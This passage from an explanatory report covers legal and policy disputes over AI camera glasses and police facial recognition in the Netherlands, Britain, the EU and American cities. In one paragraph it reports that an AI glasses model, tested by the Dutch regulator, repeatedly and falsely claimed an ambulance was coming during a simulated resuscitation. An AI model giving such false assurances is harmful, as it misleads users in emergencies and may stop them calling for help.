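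Britain may follow. Satvir Kaur, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the government was looking at ways to restrict the use of the glasses in certain settings and their sale to certain users. The Firewall, a Dutch campaigning foundation, quotes her remarks in *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt*, which also shows protest posters that activists put up in London in November.

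### The Dutch advice and the lawsuit

The Dutch regulator's advice of 19 November goes further than any other regulator's in the table, but much of it concerns danger to the wearer. The AP tested six models, which it did not name. When a tester asked one pair for help with a simulated resuscitation, it repeatedly answered, falsely, that an ambulance was on its way, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026). Someone who believed it might not call for help. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the AP advises against buying the glasses "for general use", which leaves room for people with a particular need.

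The AP also urged cafés and festivals to ban the glasses in their house rules. Several music venues had already done so because a man at a Rotterdam festival had used a pair to film women by the toilets. But the regulator can't impose a general ban by itself and says a ban would not be the solution. In *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), the campaign group Bits of Freedom objected that the AP was leaving the glasses on the market despite the risks.

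The Firewall, the online safety group Offlimits and the Dutch consumers' association have asked a court to ban sales of Meta's glasses in the Netherlands. The first two argue that the glasses breach criminal laws against filming people without their consent (Darroch, 2026, *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*). At the hearing on 26 November, Meta replied that it had not designed the glasses for secret filming and that a ban was a matter for politicians or the regulator. The campaigners had few alternatives to going to court, because the Dutch cabinet had said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban and the regulator lacks the power to impose one.

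The court will have to decide how far a seller is responsible for what its customers do. Meta's position would be strong if only a few voyeurs put bystanders at risk, since shops can sell binoculars even though some buyers spy with them. It is weaker if ordinary use causes the problem. For example, a wearer using the glasses as intended, to ask about a shelf of coffee, may send Meta a picture of the woman beside it.

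The two sides also disagree about whether people can use the glasses for facial recognition. According to The Firewall, Meta told the court that nobody can. The foundation says it is fairly easy. It has a point, because in 2024 two Harvard students streamed video from a pair of Meta's glasses to a computer, ran the faces through a search website and found strangers' names. The recognition took place outside the glasses, so Meta's statement may be true of the product as sold, but that doesn't protect strangers from being identified.

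### The case against bans

Blind people have the most to lose from restrictions on AI glasses. The glasses can describe a street, read a label or find a door while leaving both hands free for a cane or a guide dog, unlike a phone. Deaf people can use them to read live captions of what others say. People who rely on this help can't simply take the glasses off when they enter a building. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 studies, lists accessibility and health among the main uses of smart glasses.

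Exceptions can answer much of this objection, and Norway is considering them for vulnerable groups. But a blind shopper may then have to explain her disability to every guard. The wording of a ban also determines which glasses it excludes. Glasses can caption speech with a microphone and no camera, so a ban on cameras would still allow captioning. New York's courts also exclude glasses that can record only sound. Their rule applies even if the glasses have prescription lenses, so visitors who need them to see need to bring another pair.

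A second objection is that people have good reasons to film in public. Several American appeals courts have held that the Constitution protects the right to record the police at work, and bystanders' videos have exposed serious abuses. Glasses would let someone record the police without holding up a phone and angering an officer. This is a good argument against a general ban on filming in the street, but a weaker one against a ban on glasses alone, since witnesses would still have their phones. It doesn't apply to changing rooms.

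Opponents of bans also ask why the law should single out glasses when almost everyone carries a phone with a better camera. The usual answer is that people can see a raised phone and turn away or object. People can also film secretly with phones, and tiny hidden cameras are cheap, but someone has to aim a phone, while glasses point wherever the wearer looks, and Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. The comparison supports banning both devices where people undress. In the street, it is a better argument for making glasses as obvious as phones, with a sound or light that people can't miss, than for leaving them as they are.

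How far the bans can go may depend on enforcement. Court staff can check every visitor's glasses at the entrance, but a park has no such checkpoint. Manufacturers also work hard to make the glasses look ordinary, so an officer in a park would have to look closely at strangers' faces to find out who was breaking the law.

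## When may police scan faces in public without asking anyone?

Police may scan faces without asking if the law clearly permits it and limits whom they look for and where. Police don't claim that passers-by have agreed, so the legal dispute is about the rules officers follow. In England and Wales, judges found South Wales Police's rules too loose in 2020 but the Metropolitan Police's tight enough in April 2026. The government now plans a dedicated law. The EU bans police from using live facial recognition in public, but each member country may allow it for finding certain victims, preventing attacks and catching people suspected of serious crimes.

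### What replaces consent

British police don't need passers-by to agree before scanning their faces from a van on the high street. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets police process biometric data with a person's consent, or without it if the processing is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets some further conditions. Forces use the second route because wanted people are unlikely to agree to a scan. Signs near the van notify passers-by of the scanning but have no other legal effect on them.

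The main limits come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain separately from EU law. Article 8 protects private life, and Articles 10 and 11 protect free expression and peaceful assembly. A court that has to judge a scan asks three questions:

1. Does it interfere with one of these rights? The Met accepts that live facial recognition does.
2. Do the rules have the "quality of law"? The police must publish them in a form people can understand, and people must be able to foresee how the police may use them. The rules must also guard against arbitrary decisions. In a test set by Lord Sumption, a Supreme Court judge, the scope of a power must not depend in practice on "the will of those who apply it".
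3. Is the interference proportionate? The police need a legitimate aim, such as catching criminals. The scan must help to achieve it, no less intrusive method should work as well, and the benefit must outweigh the harm to people's rights.

A police force that fails on the second question loses, even if its cameras have helped catch murderers. Passing shows only that the force follows clear rules, which can still allow too much scanning.

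The European Court of Human Rights, which has the final say on the Convention, applied this test to facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and then to find him in the metro, and a Russian court fined him. The European Court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and said that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. The case was an easy one because Glukhin had protested peacefully and alone, so it doesn't settle how the court would treat a search for violent suspects.

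### Why South Wales Police lost

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that police cameras had scanned him twice, in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He wasn't on a watchlist, so the system would have deleted his data almost immediately. He sued South Wales Police, and Liberty, which represented him, calls the case the world's first legal challenge of its kind. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

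The appeal judges found that the force had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist (the "who question") and where to use the cameras (the "where question"). Besides suspects and wanted people, officers could list anyone who might be of interest for intelligence purposes, which could mean almost anybody. The force's documents set no real limit on where the cameras could go.

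The court also found that South Wales Police had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The judges held that the force should have tried to find out, because public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality. They did not find that the software was biased.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and held that it did not become more serious because other people were scanned too.

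That reasoning favours mass surveillance. If courts count each scan as almost no interference and never add the scans up, a police force could scan the whole population and the courts would find no greater interference than in scanning one person. Defenders can reply that human rights belong to individuals and that a judge has to decide the claim of the person in court. This is a reasonable limit on judges, but it gives Parliament no reason to ignore the combined effect of all the scans.

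The ruling didn't end police facial recognition. It told forces how to make it lawful, and they began writing more detailed policies.

### Shaun Thompson and the Met's new policy

On 23 February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge station misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who helps young people affected by violence, as his brother. His brother was on the watchlist, and was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson.

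According to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted that Thompson was the right man, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The human check worked in that nobody arrested the wrong man, but it left Thompson to clear his own name.

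Thompson sued the Met in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who feared that the cameras would deter people from protesting. The Met, which had decided in March to review its policy, asked the court to pause the case and published a new policy on 11 September. The Met accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and might have made its approach look more permissive than intended. Thompson and Carlo then dropped their case against the old policy, and the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The two claimants later challenged the new policy.

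The High Court therefore decided only whether the Met's policy, adopted nearly seven months after the officers' encounter with Thompson, was clear enough. It did not rule on whether the officers had treated him lawfully.

The new policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, which the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists as "use cases":

- in hotspots for crime or missing people
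- in protective security operations, such as those at major events or important infrastructure
- where specific intelligence indicates that a person the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place

The claimants concentrated on crime hotspots. William Page, a law lecturer at Birmingham, writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that the policy limits the watchlist at hotspots to five categories of people, linked to types of offence or court orders. To find the hotspots, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25% for the local police command. Officers can also take "operational experience" into account.

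The claimants argued that this phrase let officers follow their instincts, and that the Met could in practice choose almost any busy part of London. The judges rejected both arguments on 21 April 2026. They took "operational experience" to mean the whole force's knowledge, applied alongside data, and called the system "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer. The policy also requires senior approval and oversight, and a written assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest.

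| Question | South Wales Police, 2020 | Metropolitan Police, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be on the watchlist? | Suspects and wanted people, but also anyone of possible interest | For crime hotspots, five categories linked to offences or court orders |
| Where could the cameras go? | Almost anywhere | Only places that fit one of three use cases |
| Had the force met its equality duty? | No | The claimants did not raise it as a separate claim |
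| Was the use proportionate? | Yes, as it affected Bridges | The claimants did not challenge this |
| Were the rules clear enough? | No | Yes |

The new policy is better than the one in South Wales, and the judges had good reason to distinguish the two. But its limit on location is looser than it sounds. If the top 25% means the highest-scoring quarter of hexagons, about a quarter of London will always qualify, even if crime halves everywhere, because the Met compares hexagons with each other rather than with a fixed level of crime.

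The claimants had asked Martin Utley, a mathematician at University College London, to analyse how far the policy let the cameras reach. The court refused to admit his reports, saying that they concerned the technology's reach and effectiveness, whereas the case was about whether the policy was lawful. This makes sense under the test for arbitrariness, because a broad power can have clear rules, but it meant the court did not have to decide whether a quarter of London is too much.

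### What the judges were not asked

The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the Met's use was disproportionate, and they did not challenge its use at major public events or in security operations. Leaving out proportionality was understandable, since Bridges had lost on that point and won by arguing that the rules were unclear. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* notes that two of his barristers also represented Thompson and Carlo. But because the claimants did not argue proportionality, the judges could not consider whether 962 arrests justified scanning three million people.

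Page identifies other questions that the case left open. The claimants worried that the Met would use its cameras most in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but they made no separate claim under the equality duty, and the judges were not persuaded that the concern made the policy unlawful. The judges accepted that the Met may have used the same watchlist at two locations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers compile each list for one deployment. However, the case was only about the policy's wording, not how officers applied it. The judges also declined to speculate about permanent cameras like those in Croydon.

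The case also did not cover face scanning by officers on foot. In the Met's handheld trial, due to last six months, officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and compare the photos with a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). An officer with a phone chooses whom to scan, so the risk of acting on a hunch is greater than with a van that scans everyone.

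Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* asks the public to help pay for the appeal. The judgment stands unless a higher court overturns it. An appeal would probably concern the same narrow issue, because appeal courts seldom let people start a different case.

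The claimants have some reason for hope if the case reaches the European Court of Human Rights. The High Court took its definition of arbitrary decisions, those based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", from *Gillan*, a 2006 case in which Britain's highest court upheld a police power to stop and search people without suspicion. In 2010 the European Court found that power too broad and lacking adequate safeguards. The Met's facial recognition policy has more checks than that power did, so the comparison gives the claimants only limited support.

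Meanwhile, the Met has kept expanding its use of live facial recognition. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in June that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). His argument supports letting police use new technology, but it doesn't show that they should write the rules for it themselves.

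### The British government's planned law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition in England and Wales. Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* records a House of Lords debate in which one peer complained that the previous government had let use of the technology grow rapidly with "no express and specific statutory authorisation". The Scottish government, by contrast, wants to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

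The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) opened on 4 December 2025 and closed on 12 February 2026. The ministry promised to respond within 12 weeks but did so on 4 November, about six months late. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, EconoTimes reports, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its formal response to the consultation, found support for a specific law but "differing views" about what the law should contain. The ministry also said in its press announcement that the consultation showed strong support for using the technology. Its earlier survey is much better evidence of that support because it used a random sample.

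The government intends to put the new framework in the Police Reform Bill. Its main proposals are:

- Police could use facial recognition only if doing so was proportionate and based on intelligence.
- A new independent watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards.
- Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
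- Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, which the government would write in consultation with the watchdog.
- Businesses that use facial recognition against crime, including shops, would have a separate code.

The framework would also cover other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work.

The rule about intelligence could prove weak. The Home Office says police would use facial recognition only when they believe "wanted people could be present in an area", which could be true of almost any busy street in a large city. The Met already sets a higher standard for deployments based on specific intelligence, requiring that the person is *likely* to be there. If Parliament adopted the looser wording, the law might not prevent any of the Met's current deployments.

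The word "wanted" could matter more. In the same announcement, the Home Office praises the police for stopping 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. The police arrested seven of them, but most of the 86 were apparently not wanted for anything. A strict rule about wanted people would therefore prevent checks that the government presents as a success, so ministers will have to either widen the rule or give up the checks.

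Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Few people would disagree, but shoplifting, breaches of court orders and minor offences at protests are harder cases, and the law will need to specify which of them justify scanning a crowd.

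Parliament may also copy rules that the courts have never fully examined. According to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*, when a member of a parliamentary committee asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, whether the bill would also cover private companies, she referred to court rulings and existing police powers, which the bill would codify. But in the 2026 ruling, the judges tested only whether the Met's rules were clear. If the bill just wrote those rules into law, Parliament would not decide how much scanning the public should accept, which the judges said was not their decision to make.

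### What campaigners and the commissioner want

Digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June 2026 setting out what they called the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Individual organisations had also responded to the consultation, and they agreed more on the need for a law than on what it should contain.

Liberty wants the police to get authorisation before they use the cameras. In an emergency they could start without it, but would have to apply within 24 hours and stop if they were refused. Liberty also wants a watchdog that is independent of the government and the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to cover any technology that identifies, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement. It would apply the rules to councils, the tax authority and the benefits department as well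 as the police.

Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes further and calls for a halt to the rollout. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) is closer to the government's position. It supports responsible police use with effective safeguards, but insists that data protection law remain central.

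The government has accepted part of this, promising a statute, a watchdog and rules for public bodies beyond the police. It has also moved towards a separate code for businesses, which its consultation had largely left out. The same Birmingham lecturer had argued in *Two cameras, two rules* (Page) for consistent standards for police and private operators. A separate code would not go that far, though it would regulate shops more than they are now.

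The largest remaining gap is that the Home Office, in its announcement, did not commit to having a judge or another outside body approve deployments. The proposed watchdog could act against a force that broke the rules, and in extreme cases a court could issue an injunction to stop the force using the technology. That is a real penalty, but it would come after the police had scanned the crowd. Outside approval beforehand would be slower, and senior officers may know an area better than a judge. But a day's delay would rarely matter for a planned deployment, and Liberty's exception would cover emergencies.

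William Webster, the government's independent commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports the plan but on 17 November listed what was missing from it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether each use is acceptable, and which safeguards will be in the Act rather than the code. The choice between the Act and the code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily.

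Webster also asks whether the watchdog will have enough money and how anyone will make businesses comply. He has seen that practice differs between police forces, so national standards could help even if they were no stricter than the Met's. He expects the details when the government presents the bill to Parliament.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU has already answered some of Webster's questions. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The ban includes live facial recognition and covers systems with only a short delay, so that police can't avoid it by waiting a few minutes. It has three exceptions, and in each the use must be strictly necessary:

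1. Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
2. They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. They may look for a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

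Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing it, and a country may allow all three, some or none. Police must then get authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases they can start scanning first and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, limit the search in time and place, and notify national regulators.

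| | Met policy | Proposed British law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom may police look for? | Set categories, depending on the use case | Wanted people | Certain victims, missing people, sources of serious threats and suspects in listed crimes |
| Who approves it? | Senior officers | Not stated in the announcement | A judge or independent authority |
| What happens in an emergency? | Depends on the force's own procedures | Not stated in the announcement | Police may start, then apply within 24 hours |
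| Who enforces the rules? | The force and the courts | A new watchdog and the courts | National regulators and the courts |

Much of what the Met does would be hard to fit into the European exceptions. A watchlist for a crime hotspot can include people linked to several types of offence, but the AI Act only lets police search for specific people, and only for one of the permitted reasons. It would not let them scan a carnival crowd merely to check whether registered sex offenders were obeying their conditions.

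The AI Act's ban covers only law enforcement, so it doesn't apply to shops. The Act exempts systems used solely for national security. Police can also record a crowd and search the footage later, which the Act treats as high-risk but doesn't ban.

### How a call for a ban became a list of exceptions

The campaign for a complete ban began in late 2020, when a coalition of European civil liberties groups launched Reclaim Your Face. In February 2021 the coalition started a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign. The petition had collected about 80,000 signatures by the time it closed in 2022.

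The campaign had more success with institutions than with the public. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a ban on live identification by police, with three exceptions. Two months later the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own bodies, jointly called for a general ban on recognising people in public by their faces, voices, walk or other features. They wanted it to apply to private companies as well as the police. That October the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution supporting a ban on police use.

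In June 2023 the Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to adopt a position on the AI Act that included a complete ban on live identification in public. The vote covered the whole text, so it overstates support for the ban, but members had also rejected a centre-right attempt to restore the exceptions.

National governments insisted on exceptions, and they and the Parliament agreed on the final version in December 2023. The Parliament gave up the complete ban but won some tighter limits. The Commission had proposed to let police look for suspects in 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act lists 16 categories and raises that threshold to four years.

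Campaigners say the exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban. To search for one kidnapped child, police need cameras and software that can scan everyone, and once these are in place a government can find other uses for them. Statewatch calls the Act's safeguards vague at best and, at worst, easy to get round "in a myriad of situations". It advises Britain not to copy them, but Liberty wants Britain to adopt the Act's procedure for urgent cases.

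Governments reply that a complete ban would stop police from using an effective tool when a child is missing or an attack is imminent, and that a judge can prevent misuse. Their argument is convincing for those two cases, and most people would accept a brief scan of a station to find an abducted child. It is less convincing when police are looking for suspects in crimes committed years ago, because they have time to use other methods. The campaigners' worry about equipment applies mainly to permanent cameras, since police can drive a van away after the search.

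### How countries have used the rules

France allowed AI cameras for the 2024 Paris Olympics to detect things such as abandoned bags and crowd surges, but its law prohibited facial recognition. The German state of Hesse, by contrast, began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main railway station in July 2025 to look for people such as missing persons and trafficking victims, with a judge's approval. The Frankfurt system is close to what supporters of the exceptions had in mind, but it also uses the kind of fixed cameras that campaigners fear.

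Hungary tested the limits of the ban in March 2025, when its parliament made it possible to prohibit gatherings that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Pride marches. People who attended a prohibited march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them.

No exception would have allowed the police to do this live, because attending a banned march is a minor offence, far below the four-year threshold and not on the list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police send images to a forensic institute for comparison, so the government could argue that the search was not in real time. Civil liberties groups argued that the system could return results quickly enough to count as live. Whether it does depends on how long a "short delay" can be, which the AI Act does not define in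 minutes.

A marcher may have little reason to care whether the police identify her live or afterwards. They can fine her the next week as easily as on the day, and she may stay at home for fear of either. Searches after the event must still respect data protection law and the right to protest, and Hungary's searches would be very hard to justify under both. But the ban on live identification, which campaigners spent years fighting for, might not protect her.

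Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and more than 100,000 people are thought to have attended. The police later said they would not fine participants. The threat of facial recognition evidently did not prevent a large turnout, and the controversy probably drew some people who would not otherwise have come. The turnout doesn't measure how many others stayed home because they could not risk being identified.

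## Why have some American cities banned these systems while others kept them?

American cities differ because no general federal law governs facial recognition, and the Constitution gives people little protection for what they show in public. City councils often decide instead, and crime and local politics heavily influence them. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, extended a ban to private businesses the next year. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022 as killings rose. But since 2025, many cities have ended contracts for license-plate readers, largely because they fear that federal immigration agents will get the data.

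### Why the choice is local

A supermarket in Portland risks a lawsuit if it runs facial recognition on its customers, while one in New York can do so legally if it puts up a sign. Congress has not set a common rule for shops, and federal law does not specifically address police use of live facial recognition either, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). States can legislate, as Illinois did for biometric data, but many leave much of the choice to cities.

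The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and police usually need a warrant for one. But judges have long held that looking at what a person exposes to the public is not a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a driver cannot expect privacy in his movements on public roads. By that reasoning, recording faces or license plates with a street camera is not a search, because an officer on the corner could see them too.

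The main exception is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Robbery investigators had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that getting even seven days of such records is a search, although Carpenter had spent much of the time in public and a phone company held the data. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the records gave a nearly complete account of a person's movements, which police in the past could not have compiled by following him. This is close to Hartzog and Selinger's argument that people rely on information being hard to find. But Roberts added that the ruling did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras".

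The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a credit union during the hour around the crime, then asked for two hours of data on some of them. A lower court had thought two hours too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, so even brief tracking through location data can now be a search, as Crocker and Lynch (2026) explain in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The ruling does not ban police from getting such records, according to Macdonald (2026) in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*.

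Neither case was about cameras. A network that followed one face across a city for a week would resemble the phone records in Carpenter, while a single scan outside a station is more like an officer glancing at a passerby. Most city systems fall somewhere between the two, and judges could reasonably disagree about them. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a shop or an arena acting on its own, so a customer who objects to a private camera needs a statute or city ordinance that covers it.

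### Bans and votes before purchase

San Francisco's city council, the Board of Supervisors, passed its ban by eight votes to one, according to The Register's *San Francisco votes no to facial-recognition tech for cops, govt* (2019). Portland's council unanimously passed two bans in September 2020, according to the City of Portland's announcement. One applied to city bureaus immediately and the other to private businesses from January 2021. Other cities, such as Berkeley, California, require a council vote before the city buys any surveillance technology, not just facial recognition.

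| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How people can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | Using facial recognition, or information from it, on city-issued devices | City departments, including the police | Give notice, wait 30 days for a correction, then seek a court order |
| Portland's business ban | Using facial recognition in places that serve the public | Private people and organisations | Sue for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater |
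| Berkeley's vote before purchase | Acquiring surveillance technology without the council's approval | City staff, including the police | Give notice, wait 90 days for a remedy, then seek a court order |

Portland's rule is the hardest for an operator to ignore. A shop that scanned its customers for a year could owe $365,000 to a person injured by the violation. The rules in San Francisco and Berkeley give officials time to correct a mistake before anyone can sue. According to the City of Berkeley, only its council can cancel a contract that breaks the rules.

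City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* makes exceptions only for scans that another law requires, people unlocking their own phones or work devices, and face detection on social media. It makes no exception for customers who agree, so a Portland hotel could not offer face recognition to VIP guests even if everyone explicitly consented, which would be enough in Europe. This protects people who would feel pressured to agree, but it denies the service to those who would like it. The business ban does not apply to county, state or federal agencies.

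San Francisco combines its ban with a vote on other surveillance technology. Under the code of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, approval normally takes four steps:

1. The department submits a report on the technology's likely impact to the city's technology committee.
2. The committee drafts a policy for its use.
3. The committee holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation.
4. The board votes on the policy.

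The department needs the board's approval even to apply for a grant, borrow equipment or arrange for an outsider to regularly supply surveillance data. But in March 2024, San Francisco's voters exempted the police from much of the procedure. Officers may now use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy, and may keep using it after that unless the board votes to disapprove. The 2024 measure left the separate ban on facial recognition in place.

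A council vote is a kind of collective consent, similar to what British officials mean by "policing by consent". It makes the city explain a system publicly before deploying it. But it doesn't protect residents on the losing side, and a council that wants more cameras can approve every request.

### New Orleans changes its mind

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, when crime was low. By mid-2022, the city had recorded 145 killings in six months and was on course for its highest annual total since the late 1990s. The council then voted four to two to reverse the ban, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Virginia was also dropping a year-old ban on use by local police. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the wider retreat from bans to rising crime and more lobbying by the companies that make the software.

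Under the new rule, police could use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes, including murder, rape and stalking. They could use it only after a crime and as a last resort, according to French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*. City officials said a match would be a lead and could not by itself justify an arrest warrant. The two council members who voted against the rule had wanted a judge to approve each use and the police to report regularly on whether the technology worked. Those reports would have been particularly useful because they could have provided evidence on whether facial recognition reduces violence, and the ACLU of Louisiana said there was no evidence that it would.

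Meanwhile Project NOLA, a private non-profit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, was building a system the rule did not allow. The group collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and hotels. About 200 of the cameras can recognise faces as people pass, and they search for about 250 people on a watchlist that Lagarde maintains. For about two years, the system sent matches to city police officers through an app.

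New Orleans police chief Anne Kirkpatrick paused live facial recognition alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they might break the city's rule. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement behind the alerts the next month, and New Orleans became the first American city known to have a live facial recognition network.

Lagarde's control over the watchlist is the most troubling part. Some people on it are wanted by the authorities, but he adds others himself because they seem to be involved in serious crime. In 2020 British judges ruled against South Wales Police partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to list. Lagarde has that freedom in New Orleans as a private citizen. On busy days the system produces hundreds of alerts, so it probably flags some of the 250 people on the list repeatedly, makes mistakes, or both. Without published figures on false alerts, outsiders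 can't tell which.

Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. The comparison is fair when Lagarde watches a video and reports a shooting. But a neighbour couldn't watch through 200 windows day and night and pick out 250 wanted people among thousands of strangers.

Lagarde calls the cameras "a community's choice" because building owners volunteer to host them and can unplug them. A bar owner interviewed for Michigan Public said he and his staff felt safer. But people walking down Bourbon Street can't unplug them, and most seemed unaware that the cameras could recognise them.

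Kirkpatrick wants live alerts, but from a system that the police run. "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise," she said. She told the council that the benefits were plain after the Bourbon Street attack on 1 January 2025 and the escape of ten prisoners that May, when Project NOLA's cameras tracked one of the escapees, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that supporters also credit the network with a large drop in crime. The escape is decent evidence that the cameras can find a particular person, but the drop in crime is weak evidence that the network works, because killings also fell sharply in many American cities without one.

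In the summer of 2025, the New Orleans city council considered an ordinance to allow live facial recognition for missing people and 49 kinds of crime, some as minor as purse snatching. It would have banned using the data for immigration enforcement. But a Louisiana law had just made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration agencies, so officers might have had to choose between breaking the ordinance and breaking state law. One of the sponsors withdrew the proposal in August, and his spokesperson said it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

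State and federal agencies continued to receive automatic alerts from the private network during the city's pause. Lagarde said in December 2025 that he still sent city police "unsolicited" tips, and Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described the network as still operating in August 2026. The next month, New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*.

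### How police get round bans on public bodies

Police in some cities with bans have asked other forces to run face searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it* reports that San Francisco police asked a nearby force and a regional intelligence centre to run at least five searches, none of which succeeded, and that police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department. Some officers had said openly for years that they could still use facial recognition under the bans. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 of these laws.

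San Francisco's ban refers to facial recognition on city-issued devices, so it may not cover a search on a neighbouring force's computer. But it excuses staff who receive a match by accident only if they didn't ask for it, which suggests the board presumably meant to forbid asking. A clearer ban would cover any search that an officer requests, whoever runs the software.

Even so, the bans probably prevented most searches. New York's police made more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's campaign site, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so the same rate in San Francisco would have meant about 2,200 searches. Five is the known minimum, and officers had reason to keep quiet about others, but the true number would have to be hundreds of times larger to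 match New York's rate.

Project NOLA is a bigger problem for a ban that covers only public bodies, because its cameras scan everyone whether or not the police accept the results. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could avoid the constitutional limits on police. A city that wants to stop the scanning has to restrict private operators, as Portland did. If it only wants to control the police, it could forbid them to accept regular alerts from outsiders. San Francisco's approval rule covers such arrangements even when the agreement is oral, though its police can now start before seeking approval.

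### The campaign against Flock's number-plate readers

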